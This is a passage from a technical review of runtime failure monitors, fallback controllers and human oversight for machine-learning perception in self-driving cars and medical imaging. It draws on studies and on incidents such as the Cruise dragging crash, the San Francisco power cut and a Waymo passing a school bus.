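The softmax baseline is less dominant in this kind of task. *Counterfactual Context Auditing for Glioma Segmentation Failure Detection Across MRI Datasets* (2026) cites a benchmark of 3D medical scans in which disagreement between several networks was the most reliable signal of failure. Scores from a single network were less reliable when the scans differed from the training data. The paper's own method, which needs only one network and stored statistics about the training set, matched the AUROC of a three-network ensemble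 on brain tumour scans.

### Thresholds that fail on new data

Researchers normally report the false alarm rate at 95% detection using a threshold they set with the test data's labels. Developers of a car or a medical device have to fix the threshold before the product is used, and the detection and false alarm rates may then differ from those in the test.

Jaeger and colleagues set a threshold on separate data so that at most 15% of the accepted outputs would be wrong. The limit held for new images of the same kind but not for corrupted ones. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger error with simulated robot arms. A monitor whose threshold was set for a 5% false alarm rate had a rate of 26.5% on held-out tasks. The monitor still ranked failures well, so the problem was not visible in its AUROC.

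Small tests add uncertainty even when the threshold is fixed in advance. In *Taming Silent Failures* (2025), a monitor for a driving system caught 29 of 31 perception failures and raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary scenarios. The 95% interval for its detection rate runs from 79% to 98%. By the rule of three, it could still raise a false alarm in up to about 3% of ordinary scenarios. If each scenario lasted a minute, a figure assumed here for illustration, that would mean almost two false alarms an hour.

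*Drive the Thoughts* (2026) tested monitors that check whether a driving model's planned path matches its stated reasoning. The main test set had only 9 unsafe plans and 91 safe ones. One group of monitors flagged 5 or 6 of the unsafe plans, along with 28 to 44 of the safe ones. Catching 6 of 9 is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from 35% to 88%, but the false alarm rate is clearly high even in a test this small.

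### Errors with different consequences

Standard measures give all errors equal weight. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, instead calculate how hard a car would have to brake because of each error. For a missed object that moves at constant speed, this is

required braking = v² / (2(R − vt))

where v is the speed at which the car approaches the object, R is the distance and t is the reaction time, which they set at 0.3 seconds. At 50 km/h, a stationary object 50 metres ahead requires 2.1 metres per second squared, which is gentle braking. At 10 metres the figure is 16.5, well beyond the limit of 10 that Kaul and colleagues assume for emergency braking.

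They applied this and two related measures to three perception systems on two large driving datasets, and 65 to 93% of the errors fell below their thresholds for a critical error. Weighting the errors also changed which system looked better. One system reported 36,239 phantom cars and another 40,172, but the first system's phantoms lasted longer and would have caused about 50% more unnecessary slowing in total.

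The method still overstates the danger because it does not account for where the lanes are. On one data set, about 90% of the missed cars it rated critical were outside the autonomous vehicle's path. It also needs the correct answers, so developers can use it to evaluate a monitor but not to run one. It is useful for evaluation because a monitor that catches 90% of all errors could still miss most of the critical ones.

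### Frames, collisions and lead time

Drivers and passengers experience collisions rather than individual wrong frames. Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026) compared monitors at both levels in *EvoEye*. They ran Apollo, an open-source driving system, with its own perception software in a simulator, so that perception errors could occur. The test contained 100 motorway scenarios, of which 25 ended in a collision, and 177 intersection scenarios, of which 92 did. They counted a frame as unsafe if a collision followed within three seconds.

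Two of the monitors use fixed rules: one estimates the time to collision, and the other checks safe distances. SelfOracle is an autoencoder that looks for unusual camera images. FusionMonitor, the new method, is a small neural network that reads the outputs of Apollo's perception, prediction, planning and control. With thresholds set for a false alarm rate of 5% per frame, the results were:

| Monitor | Motorway: AUROC | Unsafe frames caught | Alarms that were real | Intersection: AUROC | Unsafe frames caught | Alarms that were real |
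|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | 0.711 | 23.1% | 12.9% | 0.663 | 21.6% | 32.5% |
| Safe distances | 0.688 | 31.8% | 15.9% | 0.668 | 26.9% | 37.0% |
| SelfOracle | 0.782 | 30.6% | 16.0% | 0.903 | 52.5% | 49.6% |
| FusionMonitor | 0.872 | 47.0% | 20.4% | 0.965 | 76.3% | 56.3% |

FusionMonitor performed best on every measure, but on the motorway it missed more than half of the unsafe frames, and four out of five of its alarms were false. With a stricter target of 1% false alarms, it detected 17.6% of the unsafe frames there, and the time-to-collision monitor detected none.

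Precision was higher at the intersection partly because unsafe frames were more common there, at 8.7% of all frames compared with 2.7% on the motorway. If only 1 frame in 1,000 were unsafe, which is still far more than in ordinary traffic, FusionMonitor's precision would be about 1% in both settings at the same detection and false alarm rates.

Counting collisions instead of frames can make a monitor look better than it is. On the motorway, SelfOracle raised at least one alarm before 97.3% of the collisions, and FusionMonitor did so before 81.3%. But each collision had about 59 unsafe frames, and a monitor that flagged 5% of frames at random would flag at least one of them 95% of the time. When Cheng, Briand and Xie required ten alarms in a row, which takes about half a second, SelfOracle detected 12.0% of the collisions and FusionMonitor 34.7%.

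They also measured lead time, the interval between the alarm and the collision. With three alarms in a row, the average on the motorway was 2.31 seconds for FusionMonitor and 1.10 seconds for SelfOracle. The car in Tempe needed about 2.1 seconds to stop before reaching the pedestrian, so even with an average of 2.31 seconds, many alarms could come too late. The average also excludes the collisions that the monitor missed. Cheng, Briand and Xie warn that their three-second window does not guarantee enough time to intervene.

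A detector can also score well just because failed attempts last longer than successful ones. In the robot-arm tests by Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues, every failed attempt ran until a time limit of 220 steps, so counting steps alone gave a perfect AUROC of 1.000. One monitor, which measures how long the arm has been stuck, had an AUROC of 0.979 over whole attempts but only 0.637 over their early part, when an alarm would have been most useful.

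Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues then asked whether acting on the alarms was worthwhile. In their main calculation, an alarm stops the arm and restarts the task. For one of the two robot models, stopping a failed attempt immediately saves time equivalent to about 0.23 restarts, while a false alarm wastes the equivalent of about 1.3. Because 86% of this model's attempts succeed without help, even a detector that recognised every failure at once would give a net benefit only if it raised false alarms in fewer than about 3% of successful attempts. The real monitors did better on measures of detection and timing in 61 of 75 comparisons, but acting on the alarms gave no net benefit over never intervening in any of 15 comparisons.

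These failures waste only time, whereas a car's failure can kill someone, so more false alarms could be acceptable in a car. The same calculation applies, with the harm from unnecessary braking replacing the time lost to a restart.

### Measures for an assurance case

The residual-rate formula uses the monitor's coverage, meaning the share of hazardous errors that it flags in time. To measure this, developers have to decide which errors are hazardous, record the lead time for each, and compare it with the time the fallback needs. In an invented example, a car's fallback needs 2.1 seconds, and a test contains 200 hazardous errors. The monitor flags 180 of them, but only 150 at least 2.1 seconds before impact. Its coverage is therefore 75% (95% interval 69% to 80%), even though it flagged 90% of the errors. The average lead time could still be well over 2.1 seconds, so developers should report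 the share of errors flagged in time.

For vehicles, the matching measure is the number of false alarms per hour of ordinary driving, with the same threshold and smoothing as in the coverage test. A burst of flagged frames should count as one alarm if it triggers one response. By the rule of three, showing that false alarms occur less than once in 100 hours takes 300 hours of driving without any.

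For a medical device, false alarms per clinic day are easier to judge than a percentage. In the earlier example, the stroke software's monitor produced about 500 false alarms and 16 correct ones a year. In a department that reads scans every day, this means one or two false alarms a day and a correct one about every three weeks. A hospital can use these numbers to estimate the extra work.

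## What the system does after an alarm

Even a timely alarm is useless if the system's response fails. Engineers can prove that some responses are safe, but only under assumptions that often do not hold in real traffic.

### A simple controller behind a capable one

Many safety designs for learned components follow the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in 2001. A capable but unverified controller drives the car in normal operation. The backup is a simple, verified controller that can do only something basic, such as braking. A switching rule determines which controller is in control.

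The rule has to switch to the simple controller while that controller can still prevent the crash. Suppose a car approaches a stationary queue at 20 metres per second, and the simple controller brakes at 7 metres per second squared after a delay of 0.2 seconds. The car needs about 33 metres to stop. If the rule switches 25 metres from the queue, the car hits it even though the simple controller works as designed.

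Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues state the condition formally in *Synergistic Simplex* (2026). There must be a set of states within which the simple controller can always keep the system, and the system must start in that set. The rule checks each action the capable controller proposes and replaces it if it is unsafe. However, the rule also relies on perception to determine the car's state, so a queue that perception has missed will not trigger a switch.

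In *Perception Simplex*, Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) extended the design to missed obstacles. Their safety layer uses a geometric algorithm that separates lidar points on the ground from points on objects. It doesn't label the objects, because a car can avoid an object without identifying it. The safety layer brakes if the algorithm finds an obstacle that the neural network missed and the car could hit it within the time needed to stop.

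Because the algorithm uses simple geometry, the researchers could work out how tall an obstacle must be at a given distance for the algorithm to be certain to detect it. For a lidar with a range of 75 metres, the required height was always below half a metre. A standing adult is easily tall enough, but a person lying in the road might not be until the car is closer.

They also tested the algorithm on 16 recorded street scenes with 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a collision risk. An automatic comparison matched 7,402 of them to the algorithm's detections. The researchers inspected the other 163 by hand and concluded that the algorithm had missed none, because either the labels were inaccurate or it had split one object into several. This result is encouraging, but it depends on their own judgement of the doubtful cases, and all the scenes were recorded in clear weather.

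The guarantee covers only obstacles that are stationary or moving away, so it would not have covered the woman in Tempe, who was walking across the road. However, a detector that doesn't assign labels would have avoided the problem of her label changing.

### When the monitor may use learned outputs

Perception Simplex does not know where the lanes are, so it may brake for an object beside the car's path. The network could supply the lanes, but safety standards normally keep unverified outputs out of the safety layer. Synergistic Simplex relaxes this rule according to how the output relates to the component that the safety layer checks, in this case the obstacle detector:

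- The safety layer may use an output if neither component depends on the other's output. Lane detection qualifies.
- It may not use an output that the obstacle detector also depends on, because one error could then mislead both the detector and its check.
- It may not yet use an output that depends on the obstacle detector. This would create a feedback loop, which the proof does not cover.

If the lanes are correct, the safety layer still catches every missed obstacle that it caught before. If the lanes are also wrong, neither design guarantees safety, but the new one is riskier. Let f₁ be the chance that a lane error alone leads to an unsafe action, f₂ the chance that a missed obstacle does, and f₃ the chance that the lane error misleads the safety layer. When both errors occur, the chance of an unsafe action is

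- f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ without a safety layer,
- f₁ with Perception Simplex,
- f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ with Synergistic Simplex.

With invented values of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.5, these chances are 84%, 20% and 52%. Bansal and colleagues call the added risk marginal, which is true only if f₃ is small or the two errors rarely coincide. They may well coincide, because in the tests one network produced both the lanes and the obstacles from the same sensor data. Fog could corrupt both outputs, even though they count as independent because neither feeds into the other.

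The researchers tested the design in a simulator by making the network miss a parked obstacle. When the obstacle was in the car's lane, the car crashed in all ten runs with the network alone and stopped in time in all ten with either Simplex design. When the obstacle was in the next lane, Perception Simplex finished only one of ten routes because it kept stopping unnecessarily. Synergistic Simplex finished seven, mostly by easing off the throttle instead of braking.

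A Simplex monitor also protects only the property it checks. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) gave a simulated car faulty commands, such as one to skip a required checkpoint. A Simplex monitor for collisions and other local dangers detected none of these faults, and 44% of trips succeeded with or without it. With a monitor that also predicted whether the car could still complete its trip, 73% of trips succeeded.

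### Correcting perception without stopping

A system can also respond to uncertainty by driving more cautiously. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, trained a second network to estimate which true situations could have produced a given measurement. The controller then acts on the most dangerous of them. If perception puts the car ahead at 30 metres but the true distance could be anywhere from 22 to 34, the controller acts as if it were 22.

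They tested this in a simulator with a system that follows another car and keeps its lane. Three road shapes, six kinds of weather and three controllers gave 54 scenarios. All 54 ended safely when the controllers received the true distances and positions. With the learned perception alone, only the nine scenarios in clear weather ended safely. In the other 45, the car crashed or left its lane. The correction made 33 of those 45 safe. It increased the time to finish by an average of only 2.8%, so the car was not staying safe by constantly stopping.

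In the remaining 12 scenarios, the true situation sometimes fell outside the range that the second network predicted. The controller could then plan for the worst case in that range and still not be cautious enough. On separate test data, the range included the truth 91.2% of the time, but the safety proof requires it to do so every time. The second network is also learned, so it can be wrong too, although this problem is milder than the original one.

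The controller also mattered. Nine of the 12 failures involved one controller, while another, with the same perception and correction, was safe in all 15 of its bad-weather scenarios. Some controllers probably tolerate a wrong estimate better than others. The 73% recovery rate does not apply to ordinary driving, because the researchers chose weather in which perception failed.

### The time budget at motorway speed

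A car that has to stop for an obstacle uses up distance before the brakes take effect. The table shows an invented example for a car at 120 km/h, or 33.3 metres per second, on a dry road:

| Step | Time | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor collects three suspicious frames | 0.3 s | 10 m |
| Software chooses a response | 0.1 s | 3 m |
| Brakes build up pressure | 0.2 s | 7 m |
| Car brakes at 7 metres per second squared | 4.8 s | 79 m |
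| Total | 5.4 s | 99 m |

If the system first detects the obstacle at 75 metres, the car will hit it at about 66 km/h. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 4 metres per second squared, it would need about 159 metres to stop.

Engineers can also start from the detection distance and calculate how fast the car may drive. If D is the distance available, L the total delay and a the braking rate, the car stops in time when vL + v²/(2a) is no more than D. The highest safe speed is therefore

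v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL

With a detection distance of 100 metres, a car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared after a delay of 0.6 seconds can drive at up to 120 km/h and still stop in time, with almost no margin. At 75 metres, the limit is about 102 km/h. Perception Simplex enforces a speed limit of this kind, so its guarantee may require a car to drive more slowly than the surrounding traffic.

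### Degraded modes and the minimal risk condition

Some designs gradually reduce what the car does, because stopping is not always the best response. *Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib et al., 2026) proposes first excluding a perception model that disagrees with the majority. If the scene is unlike the training data, the car switches to simpler perception without machine learning and can then continue under restrictions or stop.

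The researchers' tests in a car park covered only part of this sequence. In one test, a camera model labelled a car poster on a box as a truck, while a lidar model found no vehicle, and the disagreement triggered an emergency stop. With only two models, the system could not use a majority to decide which was right. In another test, a person lying on the ground triggered a stop because the scene was unfamiliar. The researchers have not yet tested the automatic switch to simpler perception.

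If the car cannot continue, it performs a minimal risk manoeuvre to reach the minimal risk condition. This stopped state may still be dangerous. Kröger and Brettin (2026) point out in *Automated vehicles* that it is only the least risky state available in the circumstances. They compare stopping in a traffic lane with stopping on the hard shoulder, and motorways with slower roads. A car stopped in a motorway lane is usually in the worst position, because the traffic around it is much faster.

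Moving the car out of the lane can make things worse. A damaged car might swerve into the next lane, or a remote operator might lose the connection halfway through the manoeuvre. Other drivers may not expect a stationary car to start moving. An operator may therefore have to choose between leaving the car in the lane and moving it when both risks are unacceptable.

Kröger and Brettin list nearly 30 reasons for such a stop, from power failure to flash ice, and find that current rules barely cover what should happen next. EU rules let a fully automated vehicle leave the minimal risk condition only after its own checks, an operator, or both confirm that the cause has gone, but they let the manufacturer decide the procedure. Kröger and Brettin suggest excluding places from the operational design domain if the car could not stop there with acceptable risk. A motorway section without a hard shoulder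 might be one example. This would make the fallback safer but limit where the car can drive.

### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but hit her at 18.6 miles per hour and ran over her. It stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over, with the woman trapped underneath.

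*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs these events from reports that Cruise commissioned. The taxi dragged the woman about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 miles per hour. It stopped only because her body made a wheel slip, which put the car into a degraded mode. Otherwise it might have continued for up to 100 feet. Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already pulling over. The woman survived with severe injuries.

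Cruise's software was designed to pull over or stay put depending on the type of collision, and it misclassified this one as a side impact. The decision depended on tracking data from just before the impact, when the tracking system had largely lost the woman and the car's body partly hid her from the lidar. The fallback therefore relied on the same perception system that had just failed. The investigators found no hardware or software fault, so this was another functional insufficiency.

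Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles and said in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) that with the update, the car would have stayed where it was. Koopman recommends more generally that after a collision, a car should wait briefly for remote staff before it moves. Koopman also suggests that Cruise may have favoured quick pullovers because stranded robotaxis had drawn heavy criticism for blocking traffic.

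### The San Francisco power cut

Two years later, waiting for remote staff caused problems of its own. On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to proceed. In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo said that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog and left some cars waiting.

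The timeline that Waymo (2026) gave the California regulator fits this explanation. Some lights were out by noon, but requests rose far above normal only at about 5 pm. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo says some of the stops were due to congestion or other causes, but does not say how many were due to the backlog.

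The city's transport authority, SFCTA, reported that people had to retrieve Waymo cars at least 63 times. At least three cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters at two fires. SFCTA also wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but it appears to have confused the number of stops with the number of cars. At a city hearing, Waymo declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic or how many remote staff it had for its fleet. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much understaffing contributed to the backlog.

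Suppose remote staff can answer 40 requests a minute from cars and normally receive 10. If a power cut raises demand to 60 a minute, the queue grows by 20 a minute. After 15 minutes, 300 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait seven and a half minutes. Even if the staff answer every request correctly, the response still fails because one event has triggered so many alarms at once. A test that triggers one alarm at a time would not reveal this problem.

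Waymo now has an automatic alert for sudden increases in requests for help from its cars. It can also mark an area as having a power cut, so that its cars send fewer requests. This should shorten the queue, but it also removes some human checks. Whether that is safe depends on how often those checks prevented a mistake, which Waymo did not tell the regulator.

The two incidents show that no single default response is safe. Staying put would have kept the Cruise taxi from dragging the woman underneath it, but staying put at a dark junction blocked ambulances and fire engines.

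### Fallbacks in a clinic

Diagnostic software usually has an easier fallback, because a clinician can read a scan without it. The software can withhold its result, and staff can repeat the scan or send the case for an ordinary reading. A patient having a routine screening test can often wait a day for either without harm.

A stroke patient cannot wait, and withholding the stroke software's result may achieve nothing, because the scan keeps its ordinary place on the worklist whether it has a score of 0.41 or no score. If the monitor flags the score, the patient benefits only if the hospital arranges a prompt reading. In the earlier example with 10,000 scans a year, the monitor flagged about 516. At five minutes each, reading them promptly would take about 43 hours a year, and each reading would slightly delay another patient's scan.

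Repeating a scan helps if the patient moved or the image is incomplete. It is unlikely to help if the network misread a good image, and a repeat CT scan exposes the patient to more radiation. Devices that act directly on the patient cannot wait as long. A pump that stops delivering a drug may be safe for a few minutes but dangerous after several hours, so it needs a simple backup, such as a fixed dose that a clinician has set in advance.

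Hospitals can also face many alarms at once. If a new scanner makes every image look unfamiliar, the monitor may flag every patient. Moving them all to the top of the worklist would leave the radiologists reading the scans in their ordinary order.

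## Drivers, remote staff and clinicians as error detectors

Many safety arguments rely on a person to catch the software's errors. A driver supervises a Level 2 feature, remote staff respond to requests from driverless cars, and a clinician reads a scan that software has scored. To count as an error detector, this person must be paying attention, have enough information to recognise the error and enough time to act, and be able to do the task without the software. The person's judgement must also be independent of the model's, because someone who has accepted a wrong answer will not correct it.

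An error can get through if any one of these conditions fails. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a driver is watching the road during 90% of a car's hazardous errors, recognises 90% of those, and reacts in time to 90% of the ones they recognise. The driver then prevents only about 73% of the hazards.

### How quickly drivers take over

The driver's task is easiest when the car issues a takeover request. Researchers have mostly studied this case, usually in simulators, by measuring how long drivers need to take control. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a systematic review, found that mean takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across studies and averaged 2.72 seconds. Drivers respond faster in urgent situations and more slowly when they are busy with something else. At 120 km/h, a car travels about 91 metres in 2.72 seconds, nearly the 99 metres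 that the automated car in the earlier motorway example needed to detect an obstacle and stop.

A model error often triggers no takeover request, because the software does not detect it. *From Awareness to Intent* (2026) describes these silent failures, in which the car's perception of the road or its plan does not match the actual hazard. The driver then has to notice the error as well as take over. The paper cites an experiment in which drivers braked later after a silent failure than they did when driving manually.

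Experiments on silent failures can easily make drivers seem better at catching errors than they are. In the simulator study *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), the automation steered towards a collision with a motorcycle in every automated trial. The researchers had told participants that the system might detect objects falsely and that they would need to intervene. Drivers who have used a system for months without trouble have much less reason to expect an error.

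Recordings from ordinary driving avoid this problem. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers and examined 6,206 in which the driver was keeping to a lane or following another car. In 65.6% of the cases where drivers braked or steered, they began before the system switched off.

Taking over did not end the danger immediately. In 2,031 cases, the car was closing in on the one ahead when the driver took over. Wang and Zhou calculated the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed, and found that in 78.5% of these cases its minimum was lower in the five seconds after the takeover than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its minimum about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off. An assurance case that counts a hazard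 as handled once the driver has control therefore leaves out part of the time the driver needs to resolve it.

Wang and Zhou also compared how the cars approached traffic ahead with a model of how a human driver would probably have braked. Takeovers were more likely when the car ahead loomed faster than the model predicted. This suggests that drivers detect errors partly by noticing that the car has not done what they would have done, which requires them to be watching.

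*ADAS-TO* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), an earlier analysis of the same project's data, identified 285 of 15,659 takeovers as critical, with a collision less than three seconds away or the car ahead less than 0.8 seconds in front. In 59.3% of the critical cases, signs of the hazard were visible at least three seconds before the takeover. An AI model made this judgement from a few still images and sensor readings, so the figure is rough, but it suggests that many drivers could have reacted sooner.

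Most other takeovers happened with plenty of time to spare. But the data include only takeovers, so they don't record how often drivers should have intervened but didn't. The ten most frequent contributors supplied 40% of the clips in the earlier version of the dataset, and many contributors were enthusiasts who had installed their own driver-assistance device.

### Whether drivers are watching

Drivers pay less attention as they get used to partial automation. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* followed 29 people who drove with Volvo's Pilot Assist for four weeks. In the last two weeks, they were more likely to handle a device or take both hands off the wheel when using the system than when driving manually. Two of the three groups did this more in the second half of the study. The third group was distracted more than 30% of the time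 throughout, according to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*.

Carmakers try to prevent this with driver monitoring, usually a camera that checks where the driver is looking. Two fatal crashes show how it can fail. In San Antonio in February 2024, a Ford in hands-free mode hit a stationary car at about 75 miles per hour, killing the other driver. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) found that the Ford's driver had looked away for between 14 and 20 of the last 30 seconds. In the last five seconds he had looked at the road for only one, in three glances of at most 0.4 seconds each. The monitoring system still rated him attentive, with medium to high confidence, because every glance at the road reset its timer. It had warned him 29 and 8 seconds before the crash.

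A week later in Philadelphia, another Ford in the same mode killed two people. Its monitoring system recorded the driver as looking towards the windscreen for the last five seconds before the crash, but she was probably using a phone. When investigators seated someone in the same position with a phone at the top of the steering wheel, the system classified looking at the phone as looking at the road. The driver was also impaired and travelling at 72 mph in a 45 mph zone, so inattention was not the only cause.

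Like the runtime monitors described earlier, driver monitoring is limited because it measures a proxy. It tracks the direction of gaze, but a driver can look toward a stopped car without noticing it. NTSB cites decades of research showing that people are poorly suited to monitoring automation. When a system rarely fails, the people monitoring it have little to do and many reasons to trust it.

There is some evidence that drivers respond well to attention reminders. *Operational Evaluation of a Pre-Production L2 System HMI* (2025) found 27 drivers highly responsive to them over 354,768 miles, and Malay Mail (2024) reports that drivers in a Tesla study responded in about three seconds on average, usually by nudging the wheel. However, responding to a reminder is much easier than noticing an error without one, and neither result gives the share of silent failures that drivers catch, which is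 the figure needed for an assurance case.

### The school bus in Austin

Remote staff don't have to stay alert to one road for hours, because the car contacts them when it needs help. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reported that about 70 agents were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. They answer specific questions rather than watching the cars continuously, and the car can accept or reject their advice. They can therefore catch an error only when the car is already uncertain, and not when it confidently mistakes a person for a post.

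An incident in Austin, Texas, shows that asking may not help either. At about 7:55 am on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped in the right westbound lane of East Oltorf Street to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so traffic in both directions had to stop. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from video:

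1. An empty Waymo car approached from the other direction and was the first vehicle to stop.
2. Three other cars passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it.
3. The Waymo asked a remote agent, "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. Another car passed in the eastbound lane next to the Waymo.
5. The agent, who was in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
6. The Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed.

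Nobody was hurt in the incident. The trade magazine *School Bus Fleet* said in a March 2026 headline that the NTSB had found human error to be the cause, but the NTSB's account is preliminary and gives no probable cause. The incident is one of a series, and Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) describes the federal inquiry into whether Waymo's software update fixed the problem.

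This case would count as a success in a test of uncertainty detection. The car detected its own uncertainty while it was standing still with nothing forcing it to move, and it had chosen the right action. The remote answer then replaced that safe action with an illegal and dangerous one. In the residual-rate formula, the error was covered, but detecting it prevented nothing because the response failed.

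Human advice can add errors as well as remove them. Suppose driverless cars stop for 1,000 school buses with active signals, and each car asks a remote agent whether the signals are active. If the agents wrongly answer "no" in 1% of cases, ten cars will pass a bus they had correctly stopped for. None would do so if they waited for the lights to go off and the arms to fold in. But they would then also wait behind parked buses with no signals on, which is presumably why Waymo lets them ask.

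The wording of the question may also matter. It combines whether the vehicle is a school bus with whether its signals are active, so a "no" leaves unclear which part the agent is denying. Waymo could ask about the lights and the stop arms separately, or require a second agent to agree before a car moves off. Either change would take longer, but a car that has already stopped for a bus can usually wait.

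The case also weakens the common reassurance that a car will ignore dangerous advice from a remote agent. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey on seven companies with automated vehicles, found that all seven said their cars would do this. A car can ignore an instruction to drive into an obstacle that its lidar has detected. But when it requests help because its software cannot resolve a question, it has little basis for rejecting a wrong answer.

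The report raises the possibility that the agent lacked a US driving licence or saw outdated images because of a slow connection. Neither seems likely to be the main explanation. The agent was in Michigan, and Waymo's agents without US licences work abroad. The median one-way delay for Waymo's US centres is 150 milliseconds, which is negligible for a stationary car, although an unusually long delay is possible. Delays matter more when a car is moving. At 20 metres per second, a car travels 10 metres during May Mobility's worst-case delay of 500 milliseconds.

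None of the seven companies told Markey's office how often remote staff intervene. Without knowing that and how often the staff's answers are wrong, outsiders cannot estimate how many errors remote staff prevent or cause.

### Automation bias in clinicians

A radiologist usually has more time than a driver and better information than a remote agent, but often sees the model's answer before forming an opinion. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output despite evidence against it.

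In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) measured this bias in 27 radiologists. The radiologists sorted mammograms into standard categories for how suspicious they look, using suggestions they believed came from an AI system. In fact, the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

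| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists corrected fewer than half of the wrong suggestions. If a manufacturer found that radiologists working alone were right 80% of the time, it might conclude that they would catch 80% of the software's errors. In this experiment that estimate would have been far too high, because the radiologists' errors were no longer independent of the software's. The result does not translate directly into missed cancers, since some wrong categories would have led to the same treatment.

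Training doctors to use AI doesn't necessarily stop its errors from misleading them. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors who had recently completed 20 hours of AI training, which taught them that AI advice can be wrong. All of them diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from a language model. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the advice on three of the cases. These doctors scored an average of 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for those who received correct advice. The trial used written cases, so the effect may differ with real patients.

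### Alert fatigue and loss of skill

A monitor that flags doubtful outputs could counter automation bias by telling clinicians when to be sceptical, but only if they take the flags seriously. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system*, studied reminders in the electronic records of primary care clinicians. Clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one they received during a patient's visit. Those reminders came from ordinary software rules, but there is little reason to expect clinicians to be more patient with a neural network's monitor.

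The earlier stroke example assumed that clinicians correct 90% of the errors the monitor flags, which left 5.6 missed strokes a year. If months of false alarms reduce this share to 60%, 10.4 missed strokes a year remain, even though the monitor's performance has not changed.

Clinicians may also lose the skill that makes them useful as a fallback. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after four centres in Poland introduced AI to help find polyps. Doctors found at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancerous) in 28.4% of patients before the introduction (226 of 795) and 22.4% afterwards (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

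This was not a randomised trial, so differences in the patients or a heavier workload could explain some or all of the drop. The doctors were also highly experienced, so the results don't show what happens to trainees who have always worked with AI. If the effect is real, it weakens the fallback of switching off the software after an alarm, because that relies on clinicians who can still work well without it. Measurements of their skill from before the software arrived may no longer be accurate.

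### Learning to defer

Instead of having a clinician check every output, a system can decide which cases it should leave to the clinician. Under selective prediction, described earlier, it withholds the outputs about which the model is least confident. Learning to defer also takes into account how good the clinician is at each kind of case. For a case x, the rule is to defer if

P(clinician is right | x) > P(model is right | x)

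Suppose a hospital's 1,000 scans fall into three groups, with these invented accuracies:

| Scans | Number | Model right | Clinician right | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 700 | 98% | 96% | Model |
| Blurred by movement | 200 | 80% | 90% | Clinician |
| Blockage in a small artery | 100 | 60% | 55% | Model |

The model alone would make 94 errors and the clinician alone 93. Together, using the deferral rule, they would make 74. A rule based only on the model's confidence would also send the small-artery scans to the clinician, who is slightly worse at them than the model, raising the total to 79. Neither is good at those scans, so a hospital would do better to arrange another kind of test in those cases.

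The benefit depends on the clinician staying as accurate as before. If the clinician reads only blurred scans all day and their accuracy on them falls from 90% to 80%, the total returns to 94 errors and the rule no longer reduces errors. Developers also need records of the clinician's decisions and the correct answers, and a new clinician may have different strengths.

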